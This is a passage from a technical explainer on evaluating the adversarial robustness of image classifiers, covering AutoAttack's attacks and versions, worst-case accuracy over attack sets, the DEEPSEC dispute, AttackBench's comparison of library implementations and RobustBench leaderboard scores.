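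| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 9 | 100 iterations | 1,800 |
| FAB, targeted | 9 | 100 iterations | about 2,700 |
| Square Attack | 1 | 5,000 queries | 5,000 |

The total is about 9,700 passes. Once one attack succeeds on an image, AutoAttack doesn't run the remaining attacks on it, so the average is lower, and a weak model takes much less time to test than a robust one.

In *Less is more*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues measured how long each AutoAttack stage takes and how many more images it breaks, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255. On a large adversarially trained network, the first attack took 73 seconds, the first two took 556 seconds and all four took 2,452 seconds. The last two, FAB and Square Attack, took more than three quarters of the total time and broke no further images. On two other adversarially trained models, they broke one more image in total. On a fourth model, whose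 defence makes gradients useless, Square Attack raised the share of broken images from 76.7% to 86.3%.

Melis and colleagues recommend using only the two Auto-PGD attacks on ordinary robust models and saving the full set for models suspected of gradient masking. This makes sense for repeated tests during development. For a published result, it brings back the problem AutoAttack was meant to solve, because researchers would have to judge whether their own model masks its gradients.

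The standard version has changed once in an important way. In August 2020, targeted forms of DLR and FAB replaced the untargeted forms in the original set, according to the software's documentation, *AutoAttack* (Croce and Hein, 2020). The targeted attacks are faster and more accurate, and they can handle datasets with many classes. Scores from before that date therefore come from a different set of attacks.

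A slower version called "plus" runs both untargeted and targeted attacks. It runs untargeted Auto-PGD from five starts with each of its two losses, and untargeted FAB from five starts. It also runs the targeted attacks and Square Attack. In March 2021 the developers added support for ℓ1 attacks, which limit the total size of the changes to an image.

### The version for randomised defences

The standard version is unsuitable for defences that use random numbers. In their paper, Croce and Hein adapted Auto-PGD to these defences with Expectation over Transformation, averaging 20 gradients at each step. They changed Square Attack to keep a square only if it helped on average over 20 queries, and cut the attack to 1,000 iterations to save time. They left out FAB because its adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can undo them.

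For the same reason, cross-entropy has an advantage over the DLR loss on randomised models. DLR depends only on the ratio of two gaps between logits, whereas raising the cross-entropy keeps lowering the model's confidence in the correct class, so the model is more likely to misclassify the input again on the next random draw. On a randomised CIFAR-10 model by Wang and colleagues, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 48.81% with cross-entropy and 49.37% with DLR, while Square Attack reduced it to 78.61%.

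The released software has a simpler version called "rand". It runs only untargeted Auto-PGD, once with each loss, and averages 20 gradients per step. It therefore includes no gradient-free attack, whereas most of the paper's results for randomised defences did include one.

Even with averaged gradients, AutoAttack decides whether an attack has succeeded from a single run of the model, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoAttackFix*. Suppose a randomised model misclassifies an altered image one time in ten. If it does so when AutoAttack checks, the software counts the attack as successful and stops attacking that image, although the model will classify it correctly in nine out of ten later runs. A final accuracy measured on these images would then be too high. Liu and colleagues changed how the software selects its adversarial examples. In the original AutoAttack paper, Croce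 and Hein had partly addressed the problem by classifying every adversarial example five times and keeping, for each image, the one that fooled the model most often.

### What "parameter-free" means

Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as parameter-free. It has plenty of parameters, including the momentum of 0.75, the 75% rule, the 100 iterations, the nine target classes and the size of the first square. They are simply the same for every model, dataset and norm, and the user does not set them. A standard evaluation takes two commands:

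```
adversary = AutoAttack(forward_pass, norm='Linf', eps=8/255,
                       version='standard')
x_adv = adversary.run_standard_evaluation(images, labels, bs=256)
```

The function `forward_pass` must take images with values from 0 to 1 and return logits. The batch size, `bs`, is how many images the software attacks at once. A "custom" version lets users choose the attacks and the number of restarts, so a paper that reports an AutoAttack score should also name the version.

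Other libraries let users adjust Auto-PGD's settings. In Torchattacks, users can set the number of steps, the number of restarts and the loss, and the default is 10 steps instead of 100. With 10 steps, the formula puts the first checkpoint at step 3 and the next ones at steps 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, which leaves little room for exploration.

Fixed settings prevent researchers from testing their own defence with a weak attack, whether on purpose or by accident, and make scores from different papers comparable. However, the settings are not the best for every model. One defence, by Xiao and colleagues, keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network, so the model's output jumps abruptly as the image changes and gradients are of little use. With its standard 5,000 queries, Square Attack left this model with 20.44% accuracy. When Croce and Hein allowed 10,000 queries and ten restarts,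 accuracy was 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

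## Why is the worst case over several attacks a better estimate than one attack?

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Let A be a set of attacks, a(x) the altered image that attack a returns for image x, and f the class that the model chooses. For n test images with correct classes $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the worst-case robust accuracy is

$$R(A) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{a \in A} \; \mathbb{1}\big[f(a(x_i)) = y_i\big]$$

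The term inside the sum is 1 if the model still answers correctly and 0 otherwise, so one successful attack makes the minimum 0. The set should also include the unaltered image, as an "attack" that changes nothing, so that images the model already gets wrong count as failures.

Suppose three attacks run on ten images, all of which the model classifies correctly beforehand:

| | Images broken | Accuracy left |
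|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1–5 | 50% |
| Attack B | 4–7 | 60% |
| Attack C | 8 | 90% |
| Worst case over all three | 1–8 | 20% |
| Average of the three scores | – | 67% |

An attacker who has all three attacks can try each one on every image and will fool the model on eight of the ten. The 50% score applies to an attacker who must choose one attack in advance and use it on every image. The 67% average applies only to an unrealistic attacker who picks an attack at random and never checks whether it worked. An evaluation platform called DEEPSEC nevertheless averaged its results across attacks. Averaging can also make a model look more robust when a weak attack is added. A fourth attack that fooled the model on no images would raise the average to 75%, while the worst case would stay at 20%.

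Worst-case accuracy is never higher than accuracy under the strongest single attack, because an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Adding another attack never raises the result, since it can only change an image from correct to incorrect. Worst-case accuracy is still an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, so a lower figure is closer to the truth.

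The worst case is a better estimate only if every attack stays within the perturbation budget ε. If a bug lets one attack exceed ε, its false successes lower the measured robust accuracy, and running other attacks cannot correct the error, so evaluators should check the size of each perturbation.

### How much one attack can miss

Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, complained that papers commonly listed an error rate for each attack and compared defences by the highest one. He showed that this can be almost completely wrong. If each of 100 attacks breaks a different one of 100 images, accuracy is 99% under every single attack, but 0% if an image counts as broken when any attack breaks it. He called this image-by-image method "attack bundling" and added it to CleverHans.

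Goodfellow points out that random restarts work in the same way, because each starting point amounts to a separate attack. In his test on handwritten digits, a bundle of a 40-step PGD, a 1,000-step PGD and random noise was only slightly stronger than the 1,000-step PGD alone. Adding restarts made the bundle stronger.

Taking the worst case over several attacks assumes that the attacker can try several before committing to one. An attacker with a copy of the model can do this in private. An attacker who has to query someone else's service may lose the account after sending too many suspicious inputs, and one who sees the image only at the last moment may not have time. For these attackers, the worst case may be too pessimistic.

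An attack's own score doesn't reliably show how much it adds to a set. In the example above, B breaks four images, but A has already broken two of them. C breaks only one image, but it is one that both A and B miss. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, proved that the gain from adding a given attack never increases as the set grows. Their method, AutoAE, builds a set by repeatedly adding the attack that breaks the most new images per iteration. On the model and images used to build it, such a set achieves at least 63% of the best success rate possible with the same number of iterations.

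Liu and colleagues tried two AutoAE sets on 45 leading defences from the RobustBench leaderboard, and for 29 of them found a lower robust accuracy than anyone had before. Some of the differences were tiny. For the top CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy was 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.53% under AutoAE.

### The 2020 evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on models from papers at recent machine learning and computer vision conferences. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the published figure for 48 of the 49 deterministic models. The median reduction was about four percentage points, but it was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight.

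The exception was a model by Qin and colleagues, whose robust accuracy was 52.84% under AutoAttack and 52.81% in the original paper. That paper used a version of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack. Some papers tested only part of the test set, so very small differences in either direction mean little.

AutoAttack also gave a lower figure than the published one in all nine tests of randomised defences. The gap was more than 10 points in seven of the tests, and more than 25 in three of those. Six of the nine published figures are approximate, because Croce and Hein had to extrapolate them from one paper's tables.

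Yang and colleagues reported that their randomised, adversarially trained model kept 52.8% accuracy under attack. When Croce and Hein tested it, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 30.1% with the cross-entropy loss and 31.9% with the DLR loss. Accuracy fell to 26.3% when they counted, for each image, whichever of these two attacks fooled the model more often over five runs.

### What the individual attacks missed

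These reductions have two causes. AutoAttack combines several attacks, and some of them are stronger than those in the original papers. Croce and Hein reported each attack's score separately, so we can distinguish the two effects. All the models below classify CIFAR-10, and the budget is 8/255, or the almost identical 0.031 for the models by Atzmon and Xiao.

| Model by | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
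|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Chan and colleagues | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% | 66.9% |
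| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |

Auto-PGD with cross-entropy hardly lowers the accuracy of the model by Atzmon and colleagues, while each of the other attacks lowers it by at least 33 percentage points. The same attack leaves the model by Pang and colleagues with 89.48% accuracy, but targeted DLR makes it misclassify every image, so its robust accuracy is zero. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255, an evaluator who used only Auto-PGD with cross-entropy would have ranked the Pang model first and the model that did best under all four attacks fifth.

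No single replacement for cross-entropy would have worked on every model. Square Attack is the strongest attack on the model by Xiao and colleagues, where FAB breaks no images, but the weakest on the model by Chan and colleagues, where both versions of Auto-PGD break nearly every image.

Attacks with similar scores can succeed on different images. On the model by Wang and Zhang, FAB and targeted DLR leave almost the same accuracy, but the four attacks together reduce it to 26.93%. So for at least 2.17% of the test images, FAB failed and another attack succeeded.

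The table compares the attacks across the 49 deterministic models. The last column shows the largest difference between an attack's score and that of the strongest single attack on the same model.

| Attack | Models with a lower result than published | Largest gap to the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 21 | 89 points |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 45 | under 12 |
| FAB | 39 | 59 |
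| Square Attack | 17 | 70 |
| All four together | 48 | – |

The figure for Square Attack is too low. In the appendix, Croce and Hein list another model by Pang and colleagues, tested at ε = 0.02. Square Attack left that model with 88.55% accuracy, while targeted DLR left it with 0.01%.

On each deterministic model, combining all four attacks lowered measured robustness by at most 2.2 points compared with the strongest single attack. Most of the benefit therefore comes from not having to know in advance which attack will be strongest. Targeted DLR is the safest single choice, but on the model by Xiao and colleagues it would have overstated robustness by almost 14 points compared with all four attacks.

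The individual scores are still useful for diagnosis. A gradient-free attack uses less information than a gradient-based one, so Carlini and colleagues expect it to do worse, both on average and on nearly every image. If it does better, they consider that strong evidence of gradient masking. By that test, the model by Xiao and colleagues clearly masks its gradients. Square Attack was also the strongest of the four attacks on eight of the nine models for handwritten digits, including one by Mądry and colleagues. It reduced that model's accuracy to 88.56%, compared with 90.57% for the better version of Auto-PGD, so this sign of masking can appear even when the gradients are only slightly misleading.

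### When more attacks do not help

Adding attacks helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose three attacks each miss 30% of the images that an attacker could break. If their failures are independent, all three miss the same image only 2.7% of the time. If they all fail for the same reason, they still miss 30%, and running three attacks makes the result look more reliable than it is. Carlini and colleagues give the example of PGD and the Basic Iterative Method, which are nearly identical apart from PGD's random start, so running both is less useful than running one of them and a different kind of attack.

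Three of AutoAttack's four attacks use gradients, so on a model with useless gradients the result depends heavily on Square Attack. For the model by Xiao and colleagues, all four attacks together left a robust accuracy of 18.50%, but a longer run of Square Attack lowered it to 8.0%. The longer run allowed up to 100,000 queries per image and took about ten times as much computation as all of AutoAttack. Even a varied set of attacks can therefore greatly overestimate robustness if the one attack that works is run too briefly.

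On ordinary adversarially trained models, one attack, targeted DLR, gives almost the same estimate as the full set of four. A model by Carmon and colleagues still classified 59.54% of images correctly under targeted DLR and 59.53% under the full set, a difference of one image in 10,000. On all six models that Croce and Hein tested under the ℓ2 norm, targeted DLR gave the same result as all four attacks.

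Some researchers therefore leave attacks out. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) tests a defence that replaces the last layer of existing robust models with one that compares distances. Wang drops FAB, which posed little threat to these models, and cuts Auto-PGD to 40 steps, but keeps Square Attack because the new layer makes the model's output discontinuous and its gradients unreliable. Wang's scores for the original models are about half a point higher than RobustBench's.

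Wang defines the worst case as the lowest accuracy under any attack in the set. Taken literally, this is the accuracy under the strongest single attack, which would be 50% in the ten-image example instead of 20%. The two ways of counting give almost the same result on an ordinary robust model, but they can differ by a point or two on a model that makes some attacks unreliable. Using the single strongest attack could therefore favour the new defence, and this could matter because its reported gains on CIFAR-100 are only 0.4 to 1.8 points.

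Even a varied set of attacks doesn't show how far its result is from the true robust accuracy. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) measure part of this gap with a large pool of minimum-norm attacks. For each image, they record the smallest successful change any attack in the pool found, and they call the resulting curve of accuracy against perturbation size the "attack frontier". They then build smaller sets of attacks that come close to this frontier with a fixed amount of computation.

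On 13 models not used to build the sets, the largest set, with 12,000 passes per image, lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did under the ℓ2 norm. The gap was widest on an ImageNet model, where accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new set. AutoAttack used only about 2,200 passes per image on that model because it stops at the first success. Under the ℓ∞ norm, AutoAttack was stronger by an average of 0.2 points. Scionis and colleagues conclude that attacks under this norm are close to the limit of what their pool can find. They also warn that the pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so the frontier can be far too high for a defence that masks its gradients.

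Adding attacks can only lower the measured accuracy, which can save computing time. Scionis and colleagues suggest testing a new defence first with the set of attacks that needs the least computation. If its accuracy is already below what an established defence kept under the full set, further attacks cannot close the gap, and the developers can reject the new defence in a third of the computing time. However, the established defence's score is also an upper bound on its robustness, so a stronger attack on that model could still reverse the order.

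## Do different libraries' versions of the same attack agree?

In comparisons of the libraries, versions of the same attack often differed in strength because of coding errors or different default settings. Adding more attacks to an evaluation helps little if their implementations are weak.

### The DEEPSEC dispute

Ling and colleagues presented DEEPSEC, a uniform platform for comparing attacks and defences, at the 2019 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They rewrote many published attacks and defences to fit it. Nicholas Carlini, who co-invented the Carlini-Wagner attack, responded with a poster at the same conference. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, Carlini (2019) examined the code for four attacks and one defence and found a significant flaw in each.

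In the simplest case, handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, the DEEPSEC paper reported that FGSM fooled the model on 30.4% of images, while Carlini's own version fooled the same model on 66%. Carlini ran DEEPSEC's FGSM 16 times and got an average of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. His 66% is almost five standard deviations higher, so chance can't explain the gap. Variation that large between runs also makes many of DEEPSEC's comparisons between attacks meaningless, and the paper gave no error bars. JSMA, which changes as few pixels as possible, succeeded on 76% of images in DEEPSEC and 95% in CleverHans.

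An unfinished draft of the critique describes how Carlini tested whether the attack code was at fault. He copied the weights of DEEPSEC's trained network into a TensorFlow model and confirmed that the two gave the same answers, with the same confidence, on every training and test image. He then attacked the copy with CleverHans's FGSM, which succeeded on 61% of images. DEEPSEC's original network also got 61% of the altered images wrong, which showed that DEEPSEC's own attack had missed about half of the errors.

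DEEPSEC's comparison of defences would have been flawed even if its code had been correct, because it computed adversarial examples on an undefended model and reused them on the defended ones. This is a transfer attack, although the paper described its tests as white-box. In *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), a discussion on DEEPSEC's GitHub page, Carlini compares this to running existing malware on a processor that stores the bytes of a number in a new order. The malware would fail, but the processor would be no more secure.

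A DEEPSEC developer replied that the paper had stated its scope, which was limited to an attacker who knows the model but is unaware of any defence. The developer added that adaptive attacks depend on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove a given one is the best. This is true, but replayed attacks give a much looser upper bound on robustness than attacks on the defended model. The stated scope also doesn't support the paper's broad conclusion that the defences are "more or less effective". Carlini wanted the paper to repeat the restriction wherever it drew conclusions, because a speaker at another conference had already quoted the paper as evidence that defences work against white-box attacks.

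DEEPSEC averaged its results over threat models as well as attacks. By Carlini's count, a defence's overall score corresponds to an attacker who picks the ℓ∞ norm 50% of the time, ℓ2 45% and ℓ0 (the number of changed values) 5%, then picks an attack at random. In *Paper uses averages instead of the minimum for security analysis* (2019), DEEPSEC's developer defended averages as a measure of "statistical" security, arguing that Windows 10 is more secure than Windows XP even though neither withstands every attack. Carlini agreed that security comes in degrees but pointed out that worst-case accuracy already measures those degrees.

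Replaying only the images that had fooled the undefended model also made a weak attack look strong. LLC takes one step towards the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability, and ILLC takes many small steps. Out of 1,000 images, DEEPSEC replayed 134 for LLC and all 1,000 for ILLC against an adversarially trained model. It reported success rates of 39% for LLC and 16.3% for ILLC, which correspond to about 52 known successes for LLC and 163 for ILLC.

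DEEPSEC's version of adversarial training computed the loss on a mix of ordinary and adversarial images, whereas Mądry and colleagues train only on adversarial ones. It also used a smaller network and 20 passes through the training data instead of 83. In *PGD adversarial training implementation is incorrect* (2019), the developer conceded that the loss was wrong and promised to correct it, but defended the other two choices because giving every defence the same network and training time seemed fairer. Mądry largely sided with Carlini. He wrote that a fixed network and training time can be a fair basis for comparison, but only if the other settings are tuned to suit them. DEEPSEC's repository last changed on 21 May 2019, according to Ecosyste.ms' *DEEPSEC*.

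### How AttackBench compares attacks

DEEPSEC's flaws influenced later benchmarks. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong (2020) lists the flaws and describes a platform designed to avoid them. The platform plots accuracy against the perturbation budget. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out that such curves have to be compared by eye. Their benchmark reduces each curve to a score and ranks attacks instead of defences.

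AttackBench covers 20 attacks, with code from six libraries (ART, CleverHans, Foolbox, Torchattacks, AdvLib and DeepRobust) and from the attacks' inventors. That makes 102 implementations, counting each norm separately. Cinà and colleagues ran all of them on five CIFAR-10 models and 35 of them on four ImageNet models. One model for each dataset had no defence. The CIFAR-10 models also include one by Xiao and colleagues that makes gradients useless.

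AttackBench allows each attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Limiting iterations instead would be unfair, since some attacks need more passes per iteration than others. AttackBench counts the passes with a wrapper around the model. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns correct answers and zero gradients, so the attack keeps running without crashing but can't make progress. The wrapper also records the smallest successful change to the image, because some libraries return the last image they tried even if an earlier one was better.

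Minimum-norm attacks fit this scheme directly, but AttackBench has to run a fixed-budget attack such as PGD at ten values of ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm, it starts at 1/255 and doubles ε after each failure. If the attack needs an ε of at least 5/255 to fool the model on an image, it fails at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 and succeeds at 8/255. AttackBench then tries values between 4/255 and 8/255, starting with 6/255. The ten runs share the 2,000 passes, so each gets 200, or about 100 iterations of PGD.

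The results give a curve of robust accuracy against ε for each attack. AttackBench also draws a curve for the best result of all attacks together, using the smallest change that any of them found for each image. The "local optimality" of attack a on one model is

$$\xi_a = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_a}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_*}$$

Here ρ is the model's clean accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the combined curve reaches zero. $A_a$ is the area under the attack's curve between 0 and ε₀, and $A_*$ is the area under the combined curve. An attack that never succeeds leaves accuracy at ρ throughout, so its area is ρε₀ and its score is 0. An attack that matches the best known result on every image scores 1. "Global optimality" is the average score over the models for one dataset.

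Suppose a model classifies four images correctly, and the smallest known changes that make it misclassify them are 2, 4, 6 and 8 brightness levels. Then ε₀ and ρε₀ are both 8. The area under the combined curve equals the average of the four changes, which is 5. If an attack always needs two levels more than the smallest known change, its changes are 4, 6, 8 and 10. The 10 counts as 8 because the curve ends there, so the area is 6.5 and the score is (8 − 6.5)/(8 − 5) = 0.5.

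The score depends heavily on the hardest image. If the fourth image needed 80 levels instead of 8, the same attack would score 0.97, even though it is still two levels worse on every image. An attack can therefore have high optimality and be weak at the small budgets that most papers use. Optimality also can't be converted into robust accuracy, so a 20-point gap in optimality doesn't mean that a model would look 20 points more robust at 8/255.

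### Where the versions agree and where they differ

FGSM has almost nothing to configure, and under the ℓ∞ norm its versions in five libraries got identical scores on every CIFAR-10 model. The scores of more complicated attacks varied between libraries. The table shows the local optimality, in percent, of several attacks on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model.

| Attack | Original code | AdvLib | Foolbox | Torchattacks | ART | CleverHans |
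|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ℓ∞ | – | – | 60.3 | 60.3 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | – | 95.9 | 94.6 | 97.8 | 96.8 | – |
| PGD, ℓ2 | – | 29.4 | 86.4 | 94.9 | 93.3 | – |
| Carlini-Wagner, ℓ2 | – | 94.4 | 94.4 | 84.4 | 68.8 | 95.5 |
| FMN, a minimum-norm attack, ℓ2 | 96.4 | 96.4 | 48.0 | – | – | – |

Cinà and colleagues found that the highest-ranked implementations mostly came from AdvLib, Foolbox and the original code, while those in ART, CleverHans and DeepRobust did not consistently do well. Not every attack in the first group is safe to use, and AdvLib's PGD under the ℓ2 norm is one exception. Jérôme Rony, who wrote AdvLib, also co-created AttackBench, and he and his co-authors invented several of the top-ranked attacks. They have published the benchmark's code, so others can check the ranking.

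The ranking covers untargeted, gradient-based attacks on image classifiers, nearly all with their default settings. A low score may therefore come from a poor default, an inefficient implementation or a bug. ART's Carlini-Wagner attack, for example, is inefficient. It needs the gradient of the difference between two logits, which takes one backward pass, but it computes the two gradients separately. On the model in the table, it made about 1,520 backward and 480 forward passes, while CleverHans made 1,000 of each.

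The largest gap that Cinà and colleagues discuss is in Auto-PGD, the main attack in AutoAttack. The table compares the original code with ART's version on the five CIFAR-10 models.

| Model | Original, ℓ1 | ART, ℓ1 | Original, ℓ∞ | ART, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96% | 12% | 99.0% | 93.2% |
| Certified defence | 83% | 33% | 97.8% | 62.0% |
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 89% | 42% | 99.0% | 92.6% |
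| Xiao and colleagues | 91% | 37% | 93.2% | 76.0% |
| Adversarial training with extra data augmentation | 97% | 3% | 98.4% | 63.5% |
| Average (global optimality) | 90.9% | 25.6% | 97.5% | 77.5% |

Cinà and colleagues attribute the gap to the number of random starts, which is five by default in ART and one in the original. If each start takes 200 passes, a failed attempt at one ε uses 1,000 passes with five starts instead of 200. Two failures can then use up the whole allowance, ending the search before it has narrowed down the smallest ε that works and lowering ART's score. When testing one fixed ε with no cap on passes, however, five starts normally make the attack stronger.

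The pass counts support this explanation better for ℓ∞ than for ℓ1. Under ℓ∞, ART's version averaged 1,541 passes per image and the original averaged 1,530. But ART made roughly two forward passes for every backward one, so it computed only 504 gradients to the original's 755. Under ℓ1, ART averaged 1,176 passes, so it must have stopped before reaching the cap on many images. The algorithms may also differ, since the original code in the ℓ1 comparison is a version of Auto-PGD that Croce and Hein designed for that norm in 2021, while AttackBench lists ART's simply as Auto-PGD. The 65-point gap under ℓ1 is therefore probably not due to restarts alone.

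A library's version of an attack can score higher than the original code. On ImageNet under the ℓ2 norm, the original Auto-PGD scored 36.2% and AdvLib's version scored 95.9%. Under ℓ∞, the scores were 39.1% and 97.0%. Cinà and colleagues note that the original used the cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default. The loss may matter more with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because on CIFAR-10 the two versions were within about two points of each other under both norms.

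### Crashes and silent failures

Cinà and colleagues count five programming errors in the attacks they tested and describe three crashes:

- The original code of the Brendel-Bethge attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original one, crashes unless every image in the batch is misclassified at the start.
- DeepFool in Torchattacks crashes on a batch if an image's label equals the number of classes.
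- FMN in Foolbox crashes under the ℓ0 norm when it projects the image back into the allowed range.

These errors apply to the versions available in 2024, and later releases may behave differently. A failed attack is harder to notice when it runs to the end than when it crashes, because the user gets no warning.

Torchattacks' Auto-PGD failed in this way. When AttackBench ran it on batches of 128 CIFAR-10 images, it made one forward pass per image and no backward passes. Its success rate on the undefended model was 5.2%, which is about the share of images such a model misclassifies without an attack. When run on one image at a time, the attack worked properly and matched the original code. The cause could lie in Torchattacks or in its interaction with AttackBench's wrapper.

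The failed runs also show a problem with AttackBench's figures. An attack that finds almost no adversarial examples should have an optimality near zero, but the published tables give this one 66% on the undefended model under ℓ∞. Optimality is therefore unreliable for attacks with a low success rate and should be read together with that rate.

Cinà and colleagues write in a 2025 summary of AttackBench that libraries often rewrite attacks without validating them against the original code, and they urge users to audit an implementation before relying on it. Carlini's test of FGSM is a good model for this audit. The evaluator runs the library's version and the original on the same weights and images, with the same loss, steps and restarts, and then checks both sets of adversarial examples on the original network. If the two versions' results differ by more than repeated runs of the same version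 do, at least one version has a bug or some hidden setting differs between them.

A test on a model with known results can catch errors that both versions share. PGD with a normal perturbation budget should break nearly every image on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, and it should reduce a public robust model's accuracy to near the published robust accuracy. A larger budget should never make the attack less successful, since it allows every image that a smaller one does. DEEPSEC's results failed this last check, because its attack on handwritten digits did worse with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2.

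## What does a RobustBench score show, and does it depend on the perturbation size?

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. It ranks them by the share of test images they classify correctly under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if someone has reported one. Every score applies to one dataset, one norm and one maximum perturbation size.

### The rules of the leaderboard

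*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) set the perturbation budget at 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 under ℓ2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and at 4/255 under ℓ∞ for ImageNet. Separate leaderboards measure average accuracy on images with natural faults such as blur, with no attacker.

The RobustBench team runs AutoAttack itself instead of relying on the developers' figures. Developers have to publish a paper and share the trained weights, though not necessarily with the public. The team may temporarily list a model before receiving its weights if the developers ran AutoAttack, but it marks the score as unverified.

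RobustBench excludes three kinds of defence:

- **Models with zero gradients**, such as those that round pixel values. Gradient-based attacks fail on them, and gradient-free attacks are usually weaker. BPDA can replace the missing gradients, but someone has to adapt it to each defence.
- **Models that use random numbers.** Randomness makes gradient estimates noisy, which weakens standard attacks. The answer for the same image can also change from one run to the next, so robust accuracy no longer has the same meaning.
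- **Models that run an optimisation loop at test time**, which means that they solve a search problem for each image before they classify it. Computing gradients through the loop is very difficult or expensive, and attackers usually need a loss built by hand.

Croce and colleagues argue that such defences often make attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They concede that the rules may bias the leaderboard, but they preferred reliable scores to a complete list. They plan to relax the rules if good standard tests appear. A defence's absence from RobustBench is therefore not evidence against it.

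AutoAttack can also give misleading results for some permitted models. The software prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the drop from the gradient-based attacks, which suggests gradient masking.

RobustBench also has a "Model Zoo" of more than 80 trained models, which can be loaded by name with two lines of code. Researchers used to test new attacks mostly on two well-known sets of models, one by Mądry and colleagues and one by Zhang and colleagues, and some attacks may have become tuned to those models. By 2021, the best and second-best attacks on the CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues differed by only 0.03 points.

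### What raised the scores

In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 table for ℓ∞ had 99 entries, none from a paper later than 2024. The best model had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, compared with 44.04% for the model by Mądry and colleagues. The selection below shows what changed between those two models. In a name such as WideResNet-70-16, the first number is the network's depth and the second is its width.

| Year | Network | Additional training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
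|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 (Mądry and colleagues) | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Real | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million synthetic | 87.33% | 60.73% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million synthetic | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million synthetic | 92.44% | 67.31% |
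| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The two models from 2020 come from the same paper, where additional real images raised robust accuracy by almost nine points with the same architecture. The two from 2021 also share a paper, and the larger network scored 3.5 points higher than the smaller one. WideResNet-106-16, a still deeper network in that paper, added only another 0.4 points. Between 2021 and 2023, WideResNet-28-10 improved by 6.6 points, with 20 times as many synthetic images from a better image generator.

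*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which presents the top model, reaches a similar conclusion. It credits better synthetic images, more computing power and a good balance between network size and dataset size. The best models still use adversarial training, so a higher rank may reflect a larger training run rather than a better method. RobustBench's "extra data" column does little to show this, because it does not count synthetic images and so lists the top model as using no extra data.

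A score also averages over classes, and models do much worse on some classes than on others. Croce and colleagues found that "deer" was the class most affected by ℓ∞ attacks. They also found that the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy averaged 21 points for the robust models and 4 for an ordinary one, although rescaling the logits removed most of the difference.

### AutoAttack and "best known" accuracy

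RobustBench shows two robust accuracies for each model. One comes from AutoAttack, and the other is the lowest figure that any accepted evaluation has found. The two agree for 83 of the 99 entries and differ by at most 0.13 points for another 11. The largest gaps belong to these four defences:

| Defence | Best known accuracy of the model it builds on | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
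| MeanSparse, added to the top model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, added to a 2023 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | – | 18.50% | 7.40% |

*MeanSparse* (2024) adds a step before every activation function of a trained network to block small variations around each feature's average. For example, if a feature's average is 2.0 and the blocked range is 0.1 on either side, every value from 1.9 to 2.1 becomes 2.0. This may remove small adversarial changes, but it also removes the gradient within that range. When evaluators ran Auto-PGD with BPDA, which gets around such steps, both MeanSparse models lost their apparent gains.

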